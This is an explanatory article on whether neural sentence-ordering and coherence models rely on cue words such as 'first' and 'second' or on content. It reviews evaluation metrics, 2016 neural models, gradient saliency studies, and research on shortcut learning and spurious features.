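# Do neural coherence models order text by cue words or by content?

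## What is text coherence, and how are models tested on it?

Coherence is the property of a text whose sentences connect in meaning and follow in a sensible order. A coherence model is a program that scores how coherent a text is, or that picks the most coherent order for its sentences. Such programs have uses in grading essays and in assembling summaries from several documents. Researchers usually test them by shuffling the sentences of a text and checking whether the program can recognise or restore the original order. The three sentences below condense a passage that Chen, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Neural Sentence Ordering*, took from the abstract of a paper in computability theory, here in shuffled order:

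- Our second question is whether a program can produce a short list of candidates, one of them a minimal index.
- We give some negative results and leave the positive ones open.
- Our first question is whether an algorithm can tell, for one index out of k, if it is minimal or not.

Most readers can put these sentences in order without knowing what a minimal index is (roughly, the smallest program that does a given job). "First" goes before "second", and a sentence about results probably comes last. A program could use the same cues, and its correct answer would then be no evidence that it had connected the sentences by meaning. Chen and colleagues noticed that two of their neural models gave great weight to "first" and "second". Do such models order text by its content or by cue words?

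### Coherence and cohesion

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, illustrate coherence with two short texts. Both begin with someone taking a train from Paris to Istanbul. One continues "She had to attend a conference", the other "He likes spinach". The conference is a reason for the journey, and linguists call this kind of link between sentences a coherence relation. The spinach has no obvious link to the journey, so a reader may try hard to invent one, such as a spinach shortage in France. Sentences can also cohere by staying with the same people and things, or on one topic. Longer texts get their structure from conventions, such as the plot of a folk tale or the sections of a scientific article.

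Cohesion, unlike coherence, consists of visible ties in the wording, such as repeated nouns, pronouns and connectives. Connectives are words and phrases that name the relation between two stretches of text, such as "because" or "however". *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (Farag, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of cohesion from very short stories. In "Rich was a musician. He made a few hit songs", the tie is the pronoun "He". In another story, a dog hates his treats and the owner goes to buy new "ones", which stands for "treats".

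A text can have cohesion and still lack coherence, as in the spinach text, where "he" refers back to the traveller. Text is also often coherent without cohesion. Jurafsky and Martin report that the Penn Discourse TreeBank, a collection of English text in which annotators labelled the relations between neighbouring passages, contains roughly 18,000 relations marked by a connective and another 16,000 without one. When there is no connective, the reader has to work out from the content that one sentence gives, say, the result of another.

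Cohesive ties differ in how much they reveal about order. A repeated noun links two sentences but doesn't show which comes first. A pronoun reveals more, because "He made a few hit songs" is a poor opening sentence, but the reader still has to find the sentence that introduces Rich. Order words are words or phrases that state a sentence's place in a sequence, and they are much easier to use. The sentence with "second" goes after the one with "first", whatever the two sentences are about.

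### The shuffle test and sentence ordering

In the shuffle test, also called order discrimination, a model is given an original text and a copy with its sentences shuffled, and must score the original higher. Random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, ran the test on Associated Press reports about earthquakes and US government reports on aviation accidents. For training, they took 100 articles of each kind and made up to 20 random shuffles of each article, which gave about 2,000 pairs per kind.

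Sentence ordering is the harder task. The model receives only the shuffled sentences and has to restore their original order, with no candidate order to compare against. Five sentences allow 120 orders, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. A third task, sentence insertion, falls between the two in difficulty. The experimenter removes one sentence, and the model has to find where it belongs.

These tasks became standard largely because their examples are cheap to make. Paying people to rate the coherence of thousands of texts is expensive, whereas any well-written text already has its sentences in a good order, and a computer can shuffle them automatically. Barzilay and Lapata describe their pairs as "(trivially) annotated". The supply of examples is also practically unlimited, which matters because neural networks need far more of them than earlier methods did. Chen and colleagues gathered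 about 1.1 million abstracts of research papers and trained on 884,912 of them.

The saving depends on an assumption, that the author's order is coherent and better than the shuffled ones. For the shuffle test this is mild enough, because a random shuffle of ten sentences is nearly always worse than the original. Sentence ordering needs a stronger version, in which only the author's order counts as right. Chen and colleagues illustrate the task with four sentences about Chopin. The correct order starts by calling him a great musician, goes on to his liking for music as a boy and the waltz he finished at 15, and ends with people's shock at his potential. But a writer could just as well have put the shock second and the boyhood after it. (The waltz, incidentally, is his "first waltz", and that "first" describes the waltz and has nothing to do with where the sentence goes. It stands third.)

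### Three scores

The score on the shuffle test is the share of pairs in which the model rates the original above the shuffled version. Sentence ordering needs a finer measure, and researchers mostly use three. Suppose the gold order, the one the author wrote, is 1 2 3 4 5, and a model returns 1 3 2 4 5.

The perfect match ratio is the share of texts whose whole order the model restores exactly, so this text counts as 0. Position accuracy is the share of sentences in their correct position. Sentences 1, 4 and 5 are where they should be, which makes 3/5. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of sentences instead. With n sentences there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if N of them are in the wrong relative order, then

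tau = 1 − 2N / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five sentences make ten pairs. The model reversed one pair, sentences 2 and 3, so tau is 1 − 2(1)/10 = 0.8. An exact copy of the gold order scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random orders average 0.

The alternative Chopin order is reasonable, but it gets a perfect match of 0, a position accuracy of 1/4 and a tau of 0.33 because it differs from the author's order.

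Position accuracy and tau can also differ sharply. *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering* (Lapata, 2006) compares two imaginary systems ordering ten items. One swaps only the first and last items, so its position accuracy is 0.8, but its tau is 0.24. The other makes several small local mistakes and returns 2 1 5 3 4 6 7 9 8 10. Only three items are in the right position, yet its tau is 0.82. Lapata thinks the first system's low tau is fair because swapping a document's introduction and conclusion does serious damage.

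Both measures give a lot of credit for partial knowledge. Suppose a program can identify the first and last of five sentences but guesses the order of the middle three. It gets seven of the ten pairs right and, on average, half of the other three, for an expected tau of 0.7. Its expected position accuracy is 0.6, yet it restores the full order only one time in six. The best model of Chen and colleagues showed a similar pattern, placing the opening sentence correctly in 85 per cent of abstracts, against 58 per cent for sentences in general. Its perfect match ratio was 33 per cent overall, against 8 per cent for random ordering, but it fell steeply with length, from 93 per cent for abstracts of two sentences to 0.15 per cent for abstracts of ten.

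To test whether tau corresponds to anything readers notice, Lapata had 179 people rate how easy eight news and accident texts were to understand, with each text in eight different orders. Ratings rose with tau, at a correlation of 0.45. This correlation is moderate, but one rater's scores correlated with the average of the others at only 0.56. In a second experiment, 32 people read texts sentence by sentence and read those with a high tau faster. Lapata had left out texts with connectives such as "but" and "therefore", and had replaced pronouns that pointed outside their own sentence with the nouns they stood for. So people noticed the disorder even without many of the words that link sentences.

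### From the entity grid to raw wording

Barzilay and Lapata's own model, the entity grid, tracks where nouns recur. It turns a text into a table with one row per sentence and one column per person or thing. Each cell records whether that entity appears in the sentence as subject (S), as object (O), in some other role (X) or not at all (–). In their six-sentence example about an antitrust trial, the column for Microsoft is S O S S – S. The model then calculates how often each short sequence occurs across the table. "Subject, then absent" accounts for 6 of the 75 steps from one sentence to the next, or 0.08. The model learns from pairs of original and shuffled texts which frequencies go with the original order. It scored 87.2 per cent on the earthquake reports and 90.4 per cent on the accident reports. It does not use the words themselves, and Barzilay and Lapata call it "in essence unlexicalized".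 For the abstract about minimal indices, the column for "question" would start S S whichever of the two questions came first. The grid does not record "first" or "second", so the model cannot use them.

Neural models work from the wording itself, and they soon did better on the same two sets of reports. A model in Li and Jurafsky (2016), *Neural Net Models of Open-domain Discourse Coherence*, reached 99.2 per cent on earthquakes and 93.0 per cent on accidents. The difference was much larger in sentence ordering. In *Sentence Ordering and Coherence Modeling using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Logeswaran, Lee and Radev (2018) gave the entity grid 1,000 candidate orders for each abstract from a machine-learning conference, including the correct one, and it scored a tau of 0.09. Their neural model, which picks the sentences one after another without such a list, scored 0.72. A neural model isn't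 told to look at nouns or any other particular feature, so it can pick up any word that predicts order. Logeswaran and colleagues remark that the basic version of their design tended to rely on "certain word clues".

A word can gain such influence because of how these models represent sentences. Each word has a word vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar vectors. A sentence encoder then combines the word vectors into a single vector for the sentence. Chen and colleagues tried three encoders. The simplest averages the word vectors, which ignores word order. The second, a convolutional network, slides a window over three words at a time and keeps the strongest signals. The third, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), performed best. It processes the sentence word by word and keeps a running memory of what came before.

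Chen and colleagues' model takes the vectors of two sentences and computes the probability that one precedes the other. To order a whole text, it searches for the order with the highest sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all pairs. The model is trained on pairs in the right order and the same pairs reversed, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts all its parameters, including the word vectors, to reduce the error. If sentences containing "second" nearly always follow sentences containing "first", giving those two words a large effect reduces the error. The procedure has no way to favour a connection in meaning over a cue word when both predict the order equally well. Research abstracts contain many such words, and Chen and colleagues mention "first" and "then" as the usual markers when a paper describes its method step by step.

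Developers of later models first train a large network on a great deal of ordinary text, typically by having it predict missing words, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. A network such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, also gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the "first" of "first question" and the "first" of "first waltz" can have different vectors. Farag and colleagues compared eight models on the shuffle test with articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. The best used BERT's vectors and scored 97.1 per cent, while a neural network that read entity grids scored 87.6. Access to the wording did not guarantee a high score, since a version of Li and Jurafsky's model got only 74.1. A year later Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close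 relative of BERT, directly on the shuffle test. It reached 97.8 per cent within ten minutes of training on a single graphics processor, and they doubted that so high a score had much to do with coherence.

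## What did early neural models do with "first" and "second"?

In four papers posted between June and November 2016, researchers applied neural networks to sentence ordering and looked at which words mattered to their models. Chen and colleagues, whose example was the abstract about minimal indices, had collected every abstract posted on the paper-sharing site arXiv up to 25 May 2016. They said they used abstracts partly because these "have strong logic clues". They later called "first" and "second" logic clues too, and did not regard such words as a flaw in the data.

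### Comparing sentences two at a time

Chen and colleagues' pairwise model calculates 20 probabilities for a five-sentence text, one for each pair in each direction. Beam search then builds orders from the front, starting with every sentence as a possible opening. In each round it extends each one by every unused sentence, updates the score (a sum of log probabilities), and keeps the 128 best partial orders. A five-sentence text has only 120 possible orders, so the search covers them all and any mistake comes from the probabilities. Many of these abstracts are longer (the average is 5.4 sentences), and for them the search can also drop the best order early on.

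The results for the 110,615 test abstracts, in per cent, were as follows.

| Sentence encoder | Whole order restored | Pairs in the right order | Opening sentence found | Last sentence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 28.7 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 31.6 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 60.8 |
| LSTM | 33.4 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 62.4 |
| Random order | 8.1 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |

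Averaging ignores word order within a sentence, yet on pairs the averaging model came within about three percentage points of the LSTM. Knowing which words each sentence contained was therefore enough to get most of the LSTM's score. An averaging model can also use words other than order words like "first". For example, "results" is more common near the end of an abstract than at the start.

The averaging model was also close behind the LSTM on two-sentence abstracts, ordering 89.0 per cent of them correctly. Accuracy falls steeply on longer texts partly because ten sentences make 45 pairs, and a single reversed pair makes the whole order count as wrong.

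### One abstract and its gradients

To find out which words mattered, Chen and colleagues calculated saliency, an estimate of a word's influence on a model's output. Suppose someone changes the vector of "first" very slightly and records how much the probability p(i, j), that sentence i precedes sentence j, moves in response. The gradient of p(i, j) with respect to the word's vector collects these rates of change, one for each number in the vector. Its length, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures how sensitive the probability is to the word. For a word w in sentence i, with vector e(w), Chen and colleagues add up these lengths over all the later sentences and weight each by the probability itself:

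saliency(w) = Σ p(i, j) · ‖∂p(i, j)/∂e(w)‖, summed over j = i + 1, …, n,

where n is the number of sentences. A length has no sign, so a high value means that the probability is sensitive to the word but doesn't show in which direction the word pushes it. Nor does it prove that the model would fail without the word.

The measure can't distinguish between words in the averaging model. Each word contributes 1/m of the vector for a sentence of m words, so every word gets the same gradient, and "first" scores the same as "the". Chen and colleagues could therefore compare words only for the CNN and the LSTM.

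Chen and colleagues measured word saliency in one abstract, from Teutsch and Zimand's *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (2014). They used the last three of its six sentences, which cover the "first question", the "second question" and the results. The networks were small versions of a CNN and an LSTM, with word vectors of 25 numbers instead of 200, trained only on computer science abstracts. Both showed high saliency for "first" and "second". The CNN also showed it for "algorithm" and "one", which Chen and colleagues thought were of little use for deciding the order.

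They also printed the probabilities for the two questions. The last column adds the order that each model returned for all three sentences.

| Sentence encoder | Probability that 1 precedes 2 | Probability that 2 precedes 1 | Order returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.4911 | 0.6097 | 2 1 3 |
| CNN | 0.7083 | 0.3449 | 1 3 2 |
| LSTM | 0.8744 | 0.1110 | 1 2 3 |

(The network calculates the two probabilities separately, so they don't have to add up to 1.)

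The LSTM strongly preferred the right order. The averaging model preferred the wrong one, although its input also included "first" and "second". This may be because averaging dilutes those words. Each of the two sentences is 30 words long, so "first" makes up one thirtieth of its sentence's vector, and other differences between the sentences, such as "algorithm" in one and "program" in the other, can outweigh it. An LSTM can carry the order word in its running memory from the second position to the end of the sentence. A model therefore may not use an order word in the text, even after training on many abstracts that contain such words.

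The CNN ordered the two questions correctly but put the results between them, so it still got the text wrong. "First" and "second" don't indicate where a sentence without a number belongs. To place the results, a model has to connect them with both questions or learn that sentences containing "results" usually come late.

### Choosing the next sentence

In November 2016 two groups replaced pairwise comparison with a pointer network, which builds an order one sentence at a time. At each step the network scores every candidate sentence, turns the scores into probabilities and chooses a sentence. The probability of a whole order is the product of the probabilities at each step. The pairwise model compares two sentences the same way whatever else the text contains, whereas a pointer network's choice depends on the sentences it has already placed, so a sentence with "second" can become likely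 just after one with "first".

*End-to-End Neural Sentence Ordering Using Pointer Network* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2016) came from the same laboratory as the first study and used the same arXiv abstracts. Its best model restored the exact order of 40.4 per cent of them. With averaged word vectors, the pointer network reached 33.4 per cent, the same as the pairwise model with an LSTM. The researchers also retested the three sentences about minimal indices, and this time the CNN version ordered them correctly, as did the LSTM version. The CNN version's gradients were large for individual words such as "first" and "second", whereas the LSTM version's emphasised the pattern "Our X question regarding", where X is the ordinal. The LSTM version was therefore responding to more than one word, but the pattern would fit a list of questions on any subject.

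The other pointer network comes from Logeswaran, Lee and Radev (2016), in *Sentence Ordering Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, an early version of their 2018 paper. It has an extra stage before it chooses any sentence, in which a second network makes ten passes over the whole set, each time taking a weighted average of the sentence vectors. This produces a representation of the text that doesn't depend on the sentences' input order. Without this stage, position accuracy on one set of abstracts fell from 51.6 to 37.5 per cent.

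That set consisted of 3,259 abstracts from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Logeswaran and colleagues also used about 12,000 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from the AAN collection and about 128,000 abstracts of research grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Their model placed 51.6 per cent of sentences correctly on NIPS, 58.1 on AAN and 28.3 on NSF, compared with 15.6, 19.4 and 9.5 for random ordering. Its Kendall's tau was 0.72, 0.73 and 0.51, respectively. The grant abstracts are longer, with nine sentences on average, and come from many fields. Researchers still use all three collections, and *BeDiscovER* (2025), a set of tests for current language models, includes them along with arXiv abstracts.

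### Ordinals and stock phrases

Logeswaran and colleagues also calculated gradients, in a slightly different way. They assumed that the model had placed all earlier sentences correctly, took the score of the correct next sentence, and measured how sensitive this score was to each word in that sentence. They printed four abstracts with the words shaded accordingly.

One abstract proposes a method for sorting words into classes by meaning. Its five sentences begin "In this paper, we propose", "First, we introduce", "Our model can thus be seen", "Second, we describe" and "Third, we apply". Logeswaran and colleagues observe that the model seems to use "first", "second" and "third" here, and note that Chen and colleagues had seen something similar.

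Suppose a program orders this abstract using only the facts that "In this paper, we propose" opens it and that "first", "second" and "third" come in that order. It then places "Our model can thus be seen" at random in one of the last four positions. One position is correct and gives a tau of 1, two reverse one pair of sentences and give 0.8, and one reverses two pairs and gives 0.6. The program's average score is therefore 0.8, which is higher than the neural model's average for AAN. Only the remaining 0.2 depends on recognizing that "our model" must come after the sentence that introduces the model and that "thus" draws a conclusion from it.

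Most abstracts do not number their sentences, but Logeswaran and colleagues chose them partly for their usual format: a short introduction, then the problem and the approach, and remarks on performance at the end. In another of the four abstracts, the model gave weight to "We present" and "We argue", which the researchers describe as typical of such texts. These phrases are surface cues, wording that predicts the right answer whether or not a model has understood the content. They are not order words, because neither states a place in a sequence. That abstract opens with a general statement about representation learning, without "we", and closes with a sentence reporting experiments and a percentage. As in the earlier five-sentence example, recognising just these two sentences would be enough for an expected tau of 0.7.

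The sentence vectors are consistent with this. Logeswaran and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions and found that sentences from similar positions in their abstracts lay close together, though less clearly for the NSF grants. They took this as evidence that the model had learned the high-level structure of the texts, but sentences that share a stock phrase would also end up close together.

The remaining two abstracts are harder to explain by stock phrases. In one, the words with large gradients were "salient" and "dates", and in the other they were "token", "tokens" and "tokenization". These words all describe their abstract's topic. Logeswaran and colleagues connect them with centering theory, which holds that the people and things mentioned in a coherent text recur in regular patterns. (Barzilay and Lapata's entity grid has its roots in the same theory.) If they are right, the model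 also followed the topic from sentence to sentence. Their method can't quite establish this, because they took gradients only for the words of the next sentence. The shading shows that "dates" mattered, but not whether the model had matched it with "dates" in an earlier sentence.

Picture stories give a better idea of how well a sentence's position can be judged from that sentence alone. *Sort Story* (Agrawal, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2016) used stories made of five photographs, each with a caption. One model estimated each caption's position from that caption alone, and a second step assigned the captions to the five places. It put 71.8 per cent of pairs in the right order. A model that compared captions two at a time got 73.2 per cent. Coherence consists of connections between sentences, but comparing the captions raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

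Agrawal and colleagues also drew word clouds to show which words their best model, which used the photographs as well as the text, associated with each position. It associated "party", "wedding" and "reunion" with the opening. The closing words included "finally", "afterwards", "overall" and "lastly", but also "tired", "returned" and "celebration". They call this "temporal common sense". That description fits "tired" and "returned", since people do get tired and go home after a day out, but it fits "finally" much less, because that word can close a story about anything.

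### Unrelated sentences as a remedy

In the published version of their paper, Logeswaran and colleagues treated the plain model's reliance on word clues as a problem. They addressed it by adding distractors, which are unrelated sentences from other texts, to the candidates for the next sentence. If a distractor also contains "second", the model can't choose by that word alone.

Adding a sentence from another abstract makes the task harder, but the sentence is usually about something else, so a model can reject it by its topic and then order the rest by the same cue words as before. An experiment by Gong and colleagues suggests that rejecting such a sentence is easy. They added one unrelated sentence to each arXiv abstract, and their model had to leave it out and order the rest. It did both without error for 36.6 per cent of the abstracts, compared with 40.0 per cent when there was no extra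 sentence. This is good evidence of robustness, but it is little help in determining how the model ordered the sentences that belonged together, because the experiment left their order words in place.

Neither version of Logeswaran and colleagues' paper compares ordering scores with and without distractors. In the 2016 version, they trained the models that ordered abstracts without distractors, and used them only in a separate experiment that trained the model on a large collection of books to get sentence vectors for other tasks. The published version reports the same tau of 0.72 for the NIPS abstracts. It is therefore unknown whether distractors made the model depend less on cue words.

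### Logical structure or a substitute for it?

Chen and colleagues wrote that a good model must "capture the logic of a text", and they took the weight on "first" and "second" as a sign that theirs did. The LSTM was more confident than the CNN about the two questions, so they concluded that it probably captured more "logical information". Logeswaran and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their maps and shaded abstracts, despite their remark about word clues. This view has some merit, because an author who writes "our second question" is telling the reader how the text is organised, and a model that ignored the phrase would miss that information.

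A sceptic would reply that the model may rely on cue words alone. It could order the two questions the same way if they were about cookery, without understanding what either asked. On this view, a high score on abstracts shows that abstracts contain many cue words, and a model that depends on them should do worse on texts with fewer.

Some later results support this. Liu, Zeng and Li (2020), in *Evaluating Text Coherence at Sentence and Paragraph Levels*, rebuilt both pointer networks and tested them on a wider range of texts. Their copy of Gong and colleagues' model restored 35.7 per cent of the AAN abstracts exactly but only 13.6 per cent of the picture stories, although both kinds of text have about five sentences. When ordering the paragraphs of whole documents, it restored 42.3 per cent of press releases from the US Department of Justice and 5.2 per cent of articles from *The Economist*.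 Liu and colleagues suggest that the articles are hard "perhaps" because their parts are connected more by meaning than by "hint words". Length explains some of the difference, as the articles have about ten paragraphs and the press releases about eight. The picture stories are also hard because some captions are so generic that no order is clearly right, a problem Agrawal and colleagues noticed in their own failures.

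*Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) recommends that researchers stop using sentence ordering to evaluate coherence models. Models that scored around 90 per cent or more in earlier evaluations did much worse on its collection of everyday texts. This is a reason to distrust high ordering scores, but it doesn't show that cue words inflated them.

The evidence from 2016 cannot show which of the two views is right. Chen and colleagues reported gradients for one abstract and Logeswaran and colleagues for four, and both groups chose their own examples. The arXiv test set alone has more than 110,000 abstracts, so five hand-picked ones can show that a model sometimes gives great weight to ordinals, but not how often. None of the four papers reports how many texts contain an order word, or how far the scores fall when such words are removed.

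The abstract about minimal indices is also a poor test case, because its content does little to settle the order of its two questions. The first is whether an algorithm can label programs as minimal or not, and the second is whether it can produce a short list that includes a minimal one. Teutsch and Zimand reverse this order in the introduction to their paper, then return to it a few pages later. Without the words "first" and "second", even an expert in computability theory could not be sure which question came first. A model that understood the whole abstract would therefore have had to rely on the two ordinals, as would a model that understood only those words.

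## When is relying on an order word a mistake?

Whether relying on an order word is a mistake depends on what else in the text could have shown the order and on what the test is meant to measure. Relying on "first" and "second" was reasonable for the two questions about minimal indices, but in another text the same habit could hide a complete failure to understand the content.

### What order words do for readers

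Writers number their points to help their readers. Lorch (1989), in *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes*, counts numbering as a "signal", along with titles, headings and phrases such as "in summary". He defines signals as devices that emphasise a text's content or structure without adding to the content. A textbook without them would still be coherent, but duller and harder to learn from. He treats connectives such as "because" separately, since they seem to express part of the content.

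This definition fits a text in its normal order, where the sentence with "second" already comes after the one with "first", so the word repeats what the position shows. Shuffling removes that information, and "second" may then be the only remaining evidence of where the sentence stood. Order words are therefore much more useful in sentence ordering than in ordinary reading.

Lorch and Chen (1986), in *Effects of Number Signals on Reading and Recall*, tested numbering on 120 college-age people. Each person read two texts with ten target sentences apiece, and for half of them a number preceded each target sentence. People read the numbered sentences more slowly and later recalled them in an order closer to the text's. Numbering also improved free recall, in which people reproduce whatever they remember, but made no difference when they were given cues. This suggests that the numbers helped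 people retrieve the points more than they helped people learn them.

Readers also use such phrases to anticipate what comes next. In *"On the one hand" as a cue to anticipate upcoming discourse structure* (Scholman, Rohde and Demberg, 2017), 90 people read short stories and added two sentences to each. In one story, Joseph has a job offer from Edinburgh Zoo. "On the one hand", he needs the money, because he should start paying off his student loans. The next sentence came in three versions, and the researchers counted how often people then wrote a contrast to the "on the one hand" sentence. The percentages cover all 24 stories.

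| Next sentence in Joseph's story | Continuations with a contrast |
|---|---|
| Also, his car needs a service | 79% |
| But he could defer the loans | 35% |
| But he could look for a better-paying job | 10% |

"On the one hand" appears in every version, so a program that relied on this phrase alone would predict a contrast equally often in all three. "But" can't explain the difference between 35 and 10 per cent either, because both of those versions contain it. The participants must have used the content as well as the cue to work out whether the expected contrast had already come.

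Connectives do not always help readers. Li, Allein and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?*, list studies in which connectives improved, did not affect or even harmed people's understanding. The evidence from Chinese, which has many paired connectives such as "although … but", is also mixed. *Processing causal structure sentences in Mandarin Chinese* reports shorter total reading times for part of a sentence when the sentence contained both halves of a causal pair. Scholman, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Part Discourse Markers in Chinese*, found no evidence in two experiments that the first half made the second easier to read. They think such results depend partly on what other cues the text offers. A connective adds little if the reader has already inferred the relation from the content.

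### Five phrases and 120 orders

People combine order words with content, but a program can get a perfect score without the content. For example, if the five sentences of an abstract begin "In this paper", "First", "Second", "Third" and "Results show", a program could order them using only those words. Five sentences have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. The three numbered sentences can be arranged in six ways, so fixing their relative order leaves 120/6 = 20. A rule that "In this paper" opens an abstract leaves four, because "Results show" could go before, between or after the numbered sentences. A rule that "Results show" comes last leaves one.

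| What the program knows | Orders left | Chance of a perfect match | Expected Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 0.8% | 0 |
| "First", "Second", "Third" come in that order | 20 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Also, "In this paper" opens | 4 | 25% | 0.7 |
| Also, "Results show" closes | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The program would do just as well if the rest of every sentence were nonsense. If someone swapped the text after "First" with the text after "Third", so that the method used a result before computing it, the program would still put the openings in the same order.

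Only three of the five phrases, the ordinals, are order words. The other two are stock phrases, and they reduce the number of possible orders by a factor of 20, while the ordinals reduce it by only a factor of 6.

### Is this a shortcut?

A shortcut is a rule that works on a test's data but fails in other cases that the ability being tested would handle. The idea comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could only guess when the locations changed, because it had learned to use location rather than shape.

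The moons in the original pictures were also smaller, so a rule based on shape, location or size would have worked. A test can't distinguish between such rules if its examples come from the same source as the training data. Sentence ordering has the same problem, because researchers usually train and test a model on abstracts from one collection, and the same order words occur in both the training and test sets.

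The comparison is imperfect because a star's location has nothing to do with its being a star, whereas "second" does mean second. In a closer example, also from Geirhos and colleagues, standard image networks label a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat has an elephant's skin. Elephants do have that skin texture, but the networks wrongly treat it as the definition of an elephant and ignore the shape. Order words are likewise evidence of order, but coherence involves more than order words.

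Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution a test intends is "in the eye of the beholder". The five-phrase program is good enough for someone who only wants to put numbered sentences back in order. But a researcher who takes its score as evidence that it follows connections in meaning is making a mistake. For that researcher's purpose, the five phrases are a shortcut, because a program that followed meaning could also order many abstracts without them, while this one would have to guess among 120 orders.

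### Should one word predict the answer?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter standard. In a competency problem, no single feature of the input gives any information about the right answer, so if there are two possible answers, each must have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. The paper's example is "amazing" in film reviews, which usually goes with a positive review. Negation or sarcasm can reverse it, so a competent reader does not judge by this word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to a program that only has to classify reviews, but they want it removed from a test of understanding.

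The meaning of an order word depends on its context, so a reader has to work out what it refers to. "Second" can be a unit of time, "first" can belong to a different list, and a writer can announce that she will answer the second question before the first.

The standard is less helpful for designing an ordering test. Suppose a model has to decide which of two sentences from the five-phrase abstract comes earlier. The "Second" sentence precedes two of the other four and follows two, so "second" meets the standard because it is no help on its own. "First" violates the standard, because that sentence precedes three of the other four. But the main way a program can skip the content is by using two words together. If one sentence has "first" and the other has "second", the order is clear, even if each word is uninformative on its own. Gardner and colleagues concede that the choice of what counts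 as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, so their standard could be extended to pairs of words. Half of the texts with both words would then have to put "second" before "first", which is not how people write.

In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein objects that correlations between words and answers are almost unavoidable. Even in his toy grammar for short reviews of pizza and sushi, at least one word is informative unless reviewers like both foods equally and negate exactly half of their statements, in good and bad reviews alike. He also compares two words in "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both words go with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious requires knowledge of the task, not only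 statistics. By his comparison, order words resemble "amazing", because exchanging "first" and "second" in the questions about minimal indices also changes the right order of the questions.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if another suitable word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into an example with a different answer would produce the answer in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. By contrast, "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, and nobody could tell this with the "not" blanked out. "Not" is therefore necessary here, but it is not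 sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should depend on such a word, and that the dependence is undesirable only if the model ignores other necessary features.

This is the most useful of these accounts for order words because, under it, the same word can be necessary in one text and superfluous in another.

### Three kinds of text

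In some texts, the order word is the only evidence of the order. "The first reason for moving is the rent" and "The second reason is the noise" have a fixed order only because of the ordinals. Without them, both orders are equally good, so a model that chose the other order would not have made a mistake. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, found something similar within sentences. They trained a model to put scrambled words back in order, and it was right 94.8 per cent of the time for sentences like "Sam throws the rock", in which only Sam can do the throwing. For sentences like "Sam beats John", it was right 50.6 per cent of the time. Guessing between two equally good sentences would give roughly the same score, so the result is no evidence against the model.

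Content can also leave the order open when a story has more than one possible theme. Lorch describes a 1980 experiment in which people arranged the shuffled sentences of a story with two possible themes. The order they chose depended on the title they had seen.

In other texts, the order words and the content agree, as in this recipe:

- First, crack two eggs into a bowl.
- Then beat the eggs with a fork.
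- Finally, fry the beaten eggs in butter.

Anyone who has made an omelette can order these sentences without "first", "then" and "finally", but a program that knows nothing about eggs can order them by using those three words. A perfect match is therefore equally good evidence that a model relied on content or on cue words. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. This is sensible advice for interpreting a score, but the model may still have the ability.

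The two explanations only come apart when the cue and the content conflict. Suppose someone swaps "First" and "Finally":

- Finally, crack two eggs into a bowl.
- Then beat the eggs with a fork.
- First, fry the beaten eggs in butter.

A program that relies on the order words now returns fry, beat, crack, which is impossible because nobody can fry beaten eggs before beating them. If it relies on the content instead, it returns crack, beat, fry. Neither result reads well, because the order words are wrong, but the second is clearly the order in which the cooking happened.

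People notice when a connective conflicts with the content. Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2022), in *How Robust Is Discourse Processing for Native Readers?*, had French speakers read sentences such as "Nadia is afraid of furry animals so she has always had a cat", where "but" would make sense. In the first of three experiments, 120 people read each sentence in seven short segments and were slower on the last two when the connective was wrong. A wrong "so" also slowed their answers to a question about the sentence, but a wrong "but" did not. Readers may have inferred the cause despite the "but", or imagined circumstances in which the "but" made sense. A conflict test therefore needs content that readers can't reconcile with the connective in these ways, as in the eggs example.

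### A criterion

Relying on an order word is a mistake when the content settles the order but the model still fails if the word is missing or wrong. For example, a model makes this mistake if it can't order the recipe without "first" and "finally", or if wrong order words lead it to put frying the eggs before beating them. Failing to order the two reasons for moving without "first" and "second" is not a mistake, because their content doesn't settle the order. A model may also give great weight to these words, as the early neural models did, provided it can fall back on the content.

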